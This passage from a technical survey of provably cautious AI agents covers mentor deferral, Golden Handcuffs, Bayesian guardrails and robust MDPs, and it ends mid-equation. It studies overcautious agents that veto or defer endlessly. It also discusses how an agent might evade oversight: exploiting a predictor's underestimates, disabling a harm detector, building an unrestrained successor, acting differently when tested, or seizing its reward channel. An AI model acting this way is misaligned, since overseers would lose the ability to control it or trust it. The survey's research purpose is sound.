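Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. A world that stays in the set must eventually match the true world on the results of the agent's actual actions, since it would otherwise lose its weight. If the mentor could still do noticeably better, the agent would keep deferring, learn where the mentor's actions lead and begin to take them itself. The proof gives no limit on how long this takes. Like asymptotic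 optimality, the result can hold even if the agent has already entered a trap, which only the safety theorem rules out.

The agent does more than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that pays 1 and an action that pays 0.5. For any value of β, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

### Why the agent respects precedent

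The safety theorem concerns events that depend on the history up to and including the latest action, such as "someone presses the switch". In the proof below, μ is the true world and E is an event that has never happened.

1. Imagine a feared world, μ_E, that is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterward. The agent's list contains every world that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. If a program can check for E within slightly tighter limits, μ_E is on the list too.
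2. Let c_E be the prior weight of μ_E divided by that of μ. As long as E hasn't happened, both worlds assign the same probability to everything the agent observes, so this ratio never changes.
3. The worlds outside the agent's set have a total weight below 1 − β. If μ_E has more weight than that, it must be in the set.
4. While μ_E is in the set, any plan that causes E now has a pessimistic value of zero. If another plan has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent defers to the mentor.
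5. The agent can therefore cause E only if μ has lost so much weight through misleading observations that μ_E has dropped out of the set. The inverse of μ's weight behaves like a fair bet, whose expected value tomorrow equals its value today. Nobody can expect to profit from a fair bet by waiting for it to grow c-fold and then selling, so the probability that it ever grows c-fold is at most 1/c.

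Putting these together, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

(1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world.

Suppose w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 2⁻¹⁰, which it might be if the rule "zero reward once E happens" adds 10 bits to the program for the world. To keep the failure probability at 1 percent, 1 − β must be 0.01 × 2⁻¹⁰ × 0.01, or about 10⁻⁷. The agent can then ignore only hypotheses with a combined weight of about one in ten million, and it has to plan for the worst of the rest.

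The same β covers many catastrophes at once. As long as the true world doesn't lose too much weight, the feared worlds for all events with a c_E of at least 2⁻¹⁰ stay in the set, and the guarantee holds for all these events. The 1 percent is therefore the chance of failing on at least one of them.

The designer can leave the catastrophe undefined but needs lower bounds on c_E and w(μ), which nobody knows for the real world. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could take every action for a long time at the start. If this raised the true world's weight from 0.01 to 0.5, then 1 − β could be 50 times larger. It would not change c_E, because the ratio of the two worlds' weights stays fixed until E happens.

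The theorem applies to the action that completes E, but "the agent takes an action that will probably lead to E" is also an event, as Michael Cohen points out in a post with the same title as the paper (michaelcohen, 2020). A program may need more time to check for it than for E, though, so a list of worlds large enough for E may be too small for this event.

Some dangers may require much less pessimism. In Cohen's example, an agent in Oxford has two hypotheses about its reward. It reflects either how satisfied the agent's operators are or which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which hypothesis is true. A pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its set expects little reward from doing this, because the operators would be unhappy. If the "satisfied operators" hypothesis has a weight of 0.2, any β of at least 0.8 keeps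 it in the set. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and ask readers to take the worry more seriously than the reassurance.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent maximizes expected reward over a universal prior that includes rewards as low as −L. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's highest expected value is −1 or less. Real rewards are never below 0, so the expected value can only fall that low because the prior includes hypotheses with negative rewards.

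If p is the probability the agent assigns to receiving −L forever, starting now, the agent's expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. This bound is −1 or less when p is at least 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2 percent probability of immediate and permanent ruin is enough to make the agent call on the mentor.

The agent gives ruin that much probability when something simple has just happened for the first time. Ebtekar and Cohen make this precise with stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at its end, with no marker to show where the end is. When the robot first presses the switch, the program can be short because it only has to read until a press and then halt. On an ordinary day in the middle of a routine, the program has to count the days, and specifying a typical number near one million takes about 20 bits. The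 number one million itself has a shorter description, so with a large L the agent may hand over on such a day even if nothing new has happened.

A related quantity, the stopping probability, is the chance that a program made of random bits halts exactly at the end of the history. Low stopping complexity means a high stopping probability. The safety proof combines two programs, one that simulates an ordinary world and one that reads the history. Once the second program halts, all rewards become −L. Combining them takes a fixed number of bits, so the probability the agent assigns to ruin starting now is at least a fixed fraction of the stopping probability. If L is large enough, the predicted value falls to −1 and the agent yields.

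The agent also looks one step ahead. If an action would lead to a history with too high a stopping probability, the value of that action is −1 or less. The agent acts for itself only if some action is worth more than that, so it never chooses the dangerous one. Writing K(E) for the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes E, Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that the agent will never be the first to cause E if

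L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C).

C is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on E.

A single precedent may not be enough to let the agent cause E. The agent can cause the nth occurrence of E only if n log²(n + 1) is greater than L × 2^(−K(E) − C). If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the mentors must cause E 36 times before the agent can.

The agent also needs mentors to learn. At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), it starts following a randomly chosen mentor for a stretch that lengthens slowly over time. Ebtekar and Cohen measure regret against the best mentor by squaring the shortfall in value at each step. They prove that total regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) over T steps, so the average slowly goes to zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, their bound on exploratory steps is 52 percent of the total after a billion steps and 7 percent after a trillion. Parts of the regret bound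 also grow with the square or cube of L, so stronger constraints on the agent may increase its regret during learning.

### What each extra bit costs

Mentors also act whenever the predicted value is too low. The expected number of these safety deferrals is at most

L ln(1/w) / (1 − γ),

where w is the prior weight of the true world. Each time the agent expects losses that don't come, the true world gains weight at the expense of the gloomier ones. It can gain only so much before it dominates, so the number of such false alarms is limited.

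Each extra bit needed to describe a catastrophe doubles both the required L and the bound on safety deferrals. In Cohen and Hutter's design, if prior weights fall with program length, an extra bit halves c_E and therefore the permitted 1 − β. The table assumes that w = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and C = 10, and that the rule for E adds K(E) bits to the program for the world.

| Bits to describe E | 1 − β for a 1% failure chance | Required L | Bound on safety deferrals |
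|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 1 million | 480 million steps |
| 20 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.1 billion | 490 billion steps |
| 40 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁷ steps |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 10³³ | 6 × 10³⁵ steps |

At one step per second, the bound allows about 16 billion years of safety deferrals for a catastrophe that takes 40 bits to describe. This is an upper bound, and the agent may defer far less often. But 40 bits is only five letters of ordinary text, and Cohen's example of an event worth preventing, "everyone is probably about to be dead", would take much more than that to describe unless the programming language already had most of the necessary concepts built in.

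The results in Golden Handcuffs depend much less on w, the prior weight of the true world, than Cohen and Hutter's bound does. If the program for the true world takes 1,000 bits, w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and ln(1/w) is only 693, so the bound on deferrals is about 150 times higher than in the table. The same drop in w would shrink the permitted 1 − β in Cohen and Hutter's bound by a factor of about 10²⁹⁹. The safety guarantee in Golden Handcuffs doesn't involve w at all and has no failure probability.

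### A dogmatic prior with a way out

The feared worlds in both proofs resemble the one in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which puts half its weight on a single world built to protect one policy. Both designs instead have a feared world for every simple event, each with the small weight it would get anyway. Cohen and Hutter's agent compensates for the small weight by planning for the worst case, and Ebtekar and Cohen's by making the loss enormous.

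The mentor keeps these fears from becoming permanent. When the mentor presses the switch and the factory earns 0.9 the next day, the hypothesis "zero reward forever once someone presses the switch" is refuted and loses all its weight. The robot can now press the switch too, unless another hypothesis still rules it out. Cohen and Hutter guarantee such refutations by assuming that true rewards are always at least slightly above zero. Without a mentor, the robot would be in the same position as the dogmatic agent.

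The press does not remove fears of delayed traps. It is also an experiment with real risks, so these designs shift the danger of exploring from the agent to someone who presumably knows more.

### Replacing the mentor with a prediction of the mentor

Because mentors are expensive, a designer might instead train a model to predict what a trusted person would do and keep the agent close to those predictions. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this can fail if the predictor is an ordinary Bayesian one. In their setting, the agent seeks reward under a limit on its KL divergence from the predicted behavior, which measures how improbable the agent's choices would be if the predictor were making them.

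After a simple unprecedented event, past data can't rule out that the trusted person would now start behaving in some new but simple way. The Bayesian predictor must therefore give such behavior some probability, which the agent can exploit. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the agent can switch to a nearly reward-maximizing policy while increasing its KL divergence from the predictor by roughly the number of bits needed to describe the event and the agent's goal, plus a few smaller terms. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never occurred, and this happens extremely slowly. In any environment, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

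Cohen, Bengio and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, a language model. The agent played a teacher and got more reward when a simulated student's replies sounded more positive. With a KL budget of 20 nats for a whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led to empty replies from the student and a safe, neutral score. Switching to silence used most of the budget early on, and staying silent then used little more. GPT-3.5-turbo rated these conversations better than the original model's in only 11.3 percent of comparisons. Even an agent with a budget of 10 nats moved partway toward silence. Ten nats corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1, and they doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. The experiment supports the claim that predictors assign too much probability to simple, inhuman behavior. However, silence was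 a harmless failure, and the reward-maximizing policies in the theorem are simple for a different reason.

Their remedy is pessimism about the mentor, using a predictor from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The predictor keeps a set of likely models of the mentor and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two models remain, one in which the mentor presses the switch with probability 0.3 and one in which the mentor never presses it. The lowest probabilities are then 0 for pressing the switch and 0.7 for leaving it alone, and the remaining 0.3 is the probability of asking for help.

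If the true model of the mentor is in the set, the predictor never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor does. An agent with a limited KL divergence from this predictor therefore can't do anything the mentor would never do. To keep the true model in the set with 99 percent probability when its prior weight is 0.01, the threshold for dropping models must be below 10⁻⁴. This threshold doesn't depend on how complicated the catastrophe is, because the set only has to contain the true model of the mentor, not any feared world.

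The agent still needs a person to ask. The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, so the expected number of requests over T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3). Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of this agent. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues say an ensemble of models might be a start, but they are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophes are possible.

### Objections and replies

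A pessimistic agent avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones. If no mentor can cure a certain disease, a cure would be unprecedented, so an agent that avoids causing simple new events will avoid curing it. Ebtekar and Cohen accept this limitation and suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that they are safe.

Cohen and Hutter answer that their agent can do better than its mentor without doing anything unprecedented. They tentatively suggest that people "very often" overlook patterns that are 99 percent likely to be real. That likelihood corresponds to β = 0.99, but the safety calculation above requires about 0.9999999. The difference is smaller than it looks for patterns the agent can observe repeatedly. If the pattern and chance start with equal weights, and each prediction would succeed half the time by chance, the agent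 needs 7 successes at β = 0.99 and 24 at the stricter setting. But the agent gets no evidence about an action that nobody has tried, so waiting longer would not make up for the stricter setting.

A safe β might also make the agent defer forever. Rohin Shah raises this in a comment on Cohen's post and doubts that a method that uses no knowledge of human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful. The post acknowledges that it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism people could trust. In theory, the probability of deferring goes to zero for every β below 1, so the agent can't defer forever. But the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that takes a thousand years to start acting, which in practice would be no more useful than one that never does.

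Neither agent can run on a real computer in its general form. Golden Handcuffs is incomputable, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with a very simple list of worlds. Cohen suggests an approximation in which an adversary looks for a simple model that fits past observations but predicts that the agent's plan will go badly.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) analyzes a deferral rule like that of Golden Handcuffs when a learned predictor replaces the ideal one. Let b be the largest error in the predicted probability of any outcome, over all the plans the agent considers. The approximate agent is sure to make the same deferral decision as the ideal one only if the ideal value differs from the threshold by more than (L + 1)b plus a margin for planning errors. The threshold is −1 and the maximum value is 1, so a value can be at most 2 above the threshold.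 With L at one million, b therefore has to be around a millionth or less for the guarantee to cover any value above the threshold.

Suwandi's bounds also connect b to the average error in training. Even if training covered everything the agent might do, reducing b to one millionth would require an average error of about 3 × 10⁻¹² bits per episode. Each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles L and divides the permitted training error by four. The designer can raise the threshold by (L + 1)b so that the agent defers whenever the ideal one would, but if this increase reaches 2, the agent always defers.

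The errors may also be largest where they matter most. If training reaches a situation only once in a million episodes, the prediction error there can be a million times the average. In one of Suwandi's examples, the agent chooses a string of yes-or-no actions. With 20 actions, the predictor can be badly wrong about one of the roughly one million possible strings while its average error is below 0.000001 bits. Because the error is optimistic, the agent picks that string. In another example, an ideal agent and an approximate one make identical deferral decisions, yet in one possible world the ideal agent always succeeds and the approximate one always fails. Suwandi doesn't present this as a counterexample to Golden Handcuffs, whose guarantee covers the actions between deferrals as well as the deferrals themselves. An approximate version of Golden Handcuffs would need its own proof for those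 actions.

Both designs are only as safe as their mentors. If a mentor causes a catastrophe, the theorem still holds, since the agent wasn't the first to cause one. The mentor has to avoid catastrophes but doesn't have to recognize them. Cohen and Hutter argue that people might fail to notice that an agent's complicated plan leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry out such a plan themselves. But Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor acts in a situation that the agent and the other mentors have already changed. A person who acts safely in a normal factory may not do so in one that a robot has spent a year rearranging.

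A harmless precedent can also mislead the agent. Suppose the switch is safe on most days but causes an explosion during a gas leak. Once the mentor has pressed it on an ordinary day, the agent no longer has to treat every press as unprecedented. "Someone presses the switch during a gas leak" is still a new event, but its description is longer, so guarding against it requires a larger L or a β closer to 1.

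Finally, the agent might build a successor without the same restraint. Ebtekar and Cohen consider this problem unsolved, because a mentor who takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. Starting a successor is itself an event, so an agent with a large enough L won't be the first to do it. But this helps little if the mentors routinely write and run programs, since the agent would then need a short description of how an unrestrained successor differs from an ordinary program.

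## Vetoing an action when one plausible hypothesis predicts harm

Cohen and Hutter's agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent both plan cautiously. A designer can instead leave the planner unchanged and put a separate program, called a guardrail, between it and the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guardrail that checks each action just before the agent takes it. The guardrail looks for the most cautious hypothesis that is still plausible and vetoes the action if that hypothesis assigns too high a probability to harm.

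In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio explains that the check should happen at run time because tests before deployment are only spot checks. A system can pass them and still be dangerous if real conditions differ from the tests or if it recognizes that it is being tested.

The paper compares the hypotheses to a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A vote could overrule that member, but the most worried member's estimate of harm is never lower than the correct member's. Real hypotheses aren't equally plausible, so the guardrail excludes those with very little weight.

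### The check and its two settings

Harm is a yes-or-no event, such as "a fire starts". The harm probability under a hypothesis is the chance that this event happens if the hypothesis is true and the agent takes the proposed action, given its current situation and everything observed so far. The designer then chooses two numbers.

The plausibility cut-off, α, determines which hypotheses can trigger a veto. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and adds up the weights, starting with the largest. A hypothesis is plausible if its weight is at least α times the running total, including its own weight. The veto threshold, C, is the highest harm probability the designer accepts. The guardrail vetoes the action if any plausible hypothesis gives a harm probability above C.

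Suppose the factory robot is about to press the switch, C is 5 percent, and three hypotheses remain.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of fire |
|---|---|---|
| Sound wiring | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Worn wiring | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Gas leak | 0.01 | 0.8 |

The average risk is 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.008 = 0.0098, so a guardrail that used the average would let the robot press. The cautious guardrail vetoes the press when α is 0.01 or less, because the gas leak then counts as plausible. At α = 0.05, only the two wiring hypotheses count, so the highest harm probability is 0.01 and the robot may press.

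The agent no longer multiplies a hypothesis's weight by its probability of harm. Once the gas leak hypothesis is plausible, the robot stops whether the predicted chance of fire is 6 percent or 80 percent. The action's benefit doesn't affect the veto either, even if pressing would double the factory's output. (Cohen and Hutter's agent applies a similar rule to whole policies.) Because the rule classes each outcome as either harmful or not, a designer who fears a burned neighborhood more than a scorched wall has to define two kinds of harm with separate thresholds.

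### The guarantee for independent observations

Both of the paper's main guarantees assume that the hypotheses form a finite or countable list and that the true one has positive prior weight. The simpler guarantee also assumes that observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that no two hypotheses predict the same distribution.

No cut-off is needed in this case. The guardrail uses the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability. With probability 1, after enough observations, the true harm probability never exceeds the one under this hypothesis. The true hypothesis eventually has more weight than every rival, so a rival can have a larger product only if its harm probability is higher.

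In the example, the gas-leak hypothesis has the largest product, 0.008, so the guardrail vetoes the press. It would keep vetoing the press until the hypothesis's weight fell below about 0.0011. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

The assumption that all hypotheses predict different observations excludes the hardest cases, in which no observation can distinguish a catastrophic hypothesis from a harmless one. Suppose the harmless hypothesis has a weight of 0.99 and predicts harm with probability 0.01, while the catastrophic one has a weight of 0.01 and predicts harm with probability 0.8. The guardrail uses the hypothesis with the larger product of weight and harm probability. The products are 0.0099 and 0.008, so it uses the harmless hypothesis and allows the action. If the catastrophic hypothesis is true, the guardrail has allowed an action with an 80 percent chance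 of harm.

### The guarantee for dependent observations

An agent's actions affect what it observes, so its observations are rarely independent. For this case Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee that uses the cut-off and allows hypotheses to make identical predictions. If

α < δ × (prior weight of the true hypothesis),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true harm probability is no higher than the highest one among the plausible hypotheses, at every step and for every action.

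The proof relies on the fair-bet argument that Cohen and Hutter used. The probability that the true hypothesis's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. If it never falls that low, its weight stays above α. Because the running total never exceeds 1, this keeps the true hypothesis in the plausible set, so the highest harm probability in the set is at least as high as the true harm probability.

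The chance that the guarantee ever fails is therefore at most α divided by the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If the three hypotheses in the example started with equal weights, the cut-off has these effects:

| α | Plausible hypotheses | Highest harm probability | Result at C = 5% | Failure chance at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Sound wiring | 0.001 | Pass | 60% |
| 0.05 | Sound wiring, worn wiring | 0.01 | Pass | 15% |
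| 0.005 | All three | 0.8 | Veto | 1.5% |

With a realistic number of hypotheses, α has to be far smaller. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of one in a million, keeping the chance of failure to 1 percent requires an α below 10⁻⁸. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this bound doesn't depend on the length of the catastrophe's description, because the set only has to contain the true hypothesis. But that hypothesis must give the right probability of harm, so it has to specify what counts as harm.

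The guarantee also covers only one action at a time. If every action has a true harm probability of 5 percent, exactly at the threshold, the chance of at least one harmful event in 25 actions is 72 percent.

The cut-off can help against an agent that tampers with its own alarms. Suppose "harm" could mean either that a fire has occurred or that the smoke detector has recorded one. As long as the detector works, these two hypotheses predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed, and both remain plausible if α is small enough. If the correct hypothesis also counts disabling the detector as harm, the guardrail can veto the first attempt to do so.

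### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features are valuable. On average, an arm pays one point for each valuable feature it has, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The agent can see the features but not the list, and starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible lists. It chooses arms at random, favoring those it expects to pay more.

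If a single reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the average reward expected of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Otherwise, an episode lasts 25 pulls or until the guardrail vetoes every arm. The paper's plots of deaths and rewards over 10,000 episodes show the following pattern.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
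|---|---|---|
| Knows the true list | Near zero at small C, many at C = 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over hypotheses | None at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with the true list |
| Cautious, α near 1 | Frequent | Rises with the risk taken, then starts to fall at C = 0.1 |
| Cautious, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the average, sometimes lower and sometimes higher |
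| Cautious, α near 0 | Few, even at larger C | Low |
| Largest product | Few | Low |

Many deaths occurred at C = 0.1 even with the guardrail that used the true list, because a 10 percent risk on each of 25 pulls compounds to a 93 percent chance of an explosion.

Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives a 95 percent guarantee only when α is below 0.00005, a range in which the guardrail rejected almost everything. When α is above about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee.

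The game's design explains this over-caution. The explosion limit is about 4.1 points. With α at 1/1,024 or less, every list is plausible before the first pull, including the one on which all ten features are valuable. If that list is correct, an arm with three features has a 13 percent chance of exploding, so at C = 0.1 only arms with two features or fewer pass. In about 57 percent of episodes no arm passes, and the episode ends before the agent learns anything. A guardrail that uses the average passes arms with up to four features, and about 99 percent of episodes have at least one such arm.

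In a separate run without vetoes or deaths, the cautious estimate for larger α was at least as high as the true harm probability much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. The good overall result came from less dangerous arms, so a designer testing such a guardrail should check the dangerous actions separately.

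### Vetoes that never end, and dangers that slip through

Bengio and colleagues list over-caution first among their open problems. Some simple hypotheses may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. If the robot could find out whether there was a gas leak only by pressing the switch, the veto would be permanent. An outsider could have the same effect by making a false danger sound plausible.

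Ruling out one problem can even cause a veto because of another. With α = 0.0105, the gas leak's weight is just below the cut-off. If an inspection then rules out worn wiring, the gas leak's weight rises to 0.011 and the guardrail blocks the press, even though there has been no evidence of a leak.

Raising α reduces such vetoes, but it can make the guardrail less cautious than a simple check on the average risk. Suppose sound wiring has a weight of 0.9, and forty different kinds of gas leak each have a weight of 0.0025 and a harm probability of 0.8. The average risk is about 8 percent, which exceeds a 5 percent limit. But at α = 0.01 none of the leaks is plausible on its own, so the cautious guardrail allows the action. A designer who can't use a very small α should probably run both checks and veto the action if it fails either one.

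A safe check, such as a gas detector, would remove many unnecessary vetoes. The paper suggests a mentor who demonstrates harmless behavior, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. That would help with actions the mentor is willing to take.

### Criticism

The forum draft *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that nobody can independently check the main assumption, that the true hypothesis is on the list. To know this, a designer would have to know that the system models the world well enough to predict harm, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to establish. The draft adds that if the assumption fails, the bound does not give even an approximate guarantee.

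This objection seems right about the harm bound. The paper mentions a partial fallback for independent data, in which the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. But a hypothesis can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. The posterior also may not converge. In one of the paper's examples, a coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses with any weight are that it favors heads and that it favors tails by the same amount. The weight on each swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever. If only one of them implied that an action was harmful, a guardrail could keep switching between vetoing and allowing it.

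Another problem is how to get the probabilities. In the forum post *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?*, a co-author of the paper anticipates the objection that building the Bayesian oracle is the hard part, and agrees with it. Building one may require eliciting a model's latent knowledge, which is an unsolved problem. The post describes the goal as a safety case that involves proofs, not a formal proof of safety. Finding the plausible set is also much harder than estimating the posterior, and the guardrail would have to do it for every action. If a neural network estimates the risk, the agent may learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates.

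### Follow-up work in 2026

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor to approximate the posterior, which averages over hypotheses. Their guardrail uses this predictor instead of searching for a cautious hypothesis. It blocks an output or action that would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with abstaining. LawZero, where Bengio and several co-authors work, plans to use the predictor to block harmful actions by other AI systems.

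Suppose the risk of fire is 0.001 if the robot does nothing. Pressing the switch raises the average risk to 0.0098, which multiplies the odds by about ten. A limit that lets the odds at most double would therefore veto the press, even though the average risk is well below 5 percent. The same limit would allow an action that raises the risk from 30 to 40 percent, because that multiplies the odds by only about 1.6.

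When the agent averages over hypotheses, a feared hypothesis again counts in proportion to its weight, so a very improbable one is less likely to paralyze the agent. But the 2025 bound no longer applies. The new paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues still assume that some correct model has prior weight, and argue that this is reasonable because their hypotheses can be computer programs of any length. They also assume that abstaining is safe. But abstaining carries risks for a robot deciding whether to turn on the sprinklers, and they say such cases need a separate analysis.

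They treat the risk of a whole deployment separately from the risk of each output, because many small risks can add up. A designer has to show, or assume, that the limit on each output's risk keeps the total risk acceptable.

A guardrail's estimate can also change the risk it describes, if people act on it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks how likely a startup is to succeed. Investors read the answer too, so forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 might each prove accurate if announced. Heitzig proposes that the predictor report a set of probabilities, chosen by a fixed rule, so that it can't influence events by choosing one of them. For simple questions the set can be an interval. A guardrail that received an interval for the probability of harm could compare its upper end with the veto threshold. This would restore some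 caution about the effects of announcing an estimate, but not about which hypothesis is true.

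## Planning for the worst model in a set, and why it is often too cautious

Bengio and colleagues' guardrail judges each action by the most alarming hypothesis that is still plausible. A planner can judge whole policies similarly. It starts with an ambiguity set, a set of models it treats as possible without assigning them probabilities, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across the set. Under this rule, called maximin, a catastrophe hypothesis no longer has a weight; it counts in full if it is in the set and is ignored otherwise. Cohen and Hutter's agent builds its set from a prior, but most robust planners use data or engineering judgment.

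### Robust Markov decision processes

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the planner knows the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. In a robust one, it knows only that they lie in an ambiguity set 𝒫, and it looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over p in 𝒫 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

This resembles a game in which the planner chooses a policy and an imaginary adversary then chooses the worst model for it. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, date the first work on such problems to the 1970s. The standard solution came in 2005, from Garud Iyengar and, separately, from Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. It applies when the adversary can choose separately for each state and action, from a set 𝒫(s, a). The value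 of each state then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′)].

The planner starts with a guess at V and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle.

Suppose the factory robot can earn 0.5 a day from the first production line, which is safe, or 0.9 a day from both lines together. Running both may start a fire that ends all earnings. The engineers know only that the daily chance of a fire is between 0 and 1 percent. With γ = 0.99, the adversary picks 1 percent, and running both lines is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 45.2. The first line alone is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50, so the robot never starts the second. If the true chance of fire is 0.1 percent, running both is worth 81.9, and the robot gives up 39 percent of the possible value. The robot would run both lines only if the upper bound were below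 0.81 percent.

### Maxmin expected utility

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave maximin its foundation in decision theory in 1989. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if they had a set of priors and ranked each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. The distinctive condition is aversion to uncertainty, which means that a person who finds two uncertain bets equally attractive likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because the mixture is a hedge.

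Daniel Ellsberg's urn example shows what the theory can explain. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single prior fits both choices, because the first implies that the probability of black is below 1/3 and the second implies that it is above 1/3. If the set contains every possible proportion, the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Maximin therefore recommends both popular choices.

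The set in this theorem comes from the person's preferences, so a large set may reflect great ignorance or a strong dislike of ignorance. The same seems true of an agent's ambiguity set. The designer can use data to judge which models are plausible, but choosing how implausible a model must be to leave it out is partly a decision about how cautious the agent should be.

### Why every state can go wrong at once

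An ambiguity set is (s, a)-rectangular if it contains every combination of the distributions allowed for the separate states and actions. The robust Bellman equation works for such sets because the adversary's choice at one state doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere, so the planner can find the worst distribution at each state separately. Ho and colleagues note that without such structure, even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy is NP-hard, and the best policy may have to randomize and depend on the whole history. They cite a 2024 proof that rectangular sets, including a somewhat broader type described below, are essentially the only ones that allow this step-by-step planning for all rewards.

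The drawback of this convenience is that the adversary can make everything go wrong at once. Suppose a job has ten stages, each of which pays 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the alternative is a guaranteed 5. An agent using rectangular maximin assumes that all ten stages fail, values the job at 0 and takes the alternative. If each stage independently has a 5 percent chance of failing, the job pays 9.5 on average. All ten stages fail about once in 10¹³ runs, and the job pays less than 5 about once in 360,000.

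*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes a 2003 experiment in which Gaskett tested Q̂-learning, a worst-case version of a standard learning algorithm, in a small world with a cliff and some randomness. Q̂-learning keeps the lowest estimate it has ever had of each action's value, so one piece of bad luck lowers the estimate permanently. Gaskett found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. He then tried giving some weight to the best next action and some to the worst. With equal weights, the agent was about as pessimistic as before, though it sometimes reached the goal. The experiment is only indirect evidence about robust Markov decision processes, because Q̂-learning plans for the worst possible outcome, which is harsher than planning for the worst model and averaging over outcomes within it.

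### Limiting how many things go wrong

The most direct remedy is to limit the adversary to a few failures. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) give each state a nominal model, which is the designer's best estimate, and let at most D states depart from it. With D = 2, the ten-stage job scores 8 and the planner accepts it.

If failures are independent, a designer can derive D from their expected number m. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of failures is no more than

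m + (ln(1/δ)/3) × (1 + √(1 + 18m/ln(1/δ))).

For ten stages with a 5 percent failure rate, m is 0.5. At 99 percent confidence the formula gives 4.7, so the designer should allow for four failures, and the job still scores 6. An exact calculation gives three failures. For a hundred stages the formula gives 13, a much smaller share of the stages, because independent failures tend to average out over a long job.

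How hard the planning problem is depends on what the agent can observe. In the easier version, the agent sees each departure from the nominal model after it happens, as a helicopter pilot sees a storm, and the adversary can also adapt as events unfold. The planner then treats the number of failures left, d, as part of the state and works backward from the end. For the ten-stage job with n stages to go, this means

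v(n, d) = min{1 + v(n − 1, d), v(n − 1, d − 1)},

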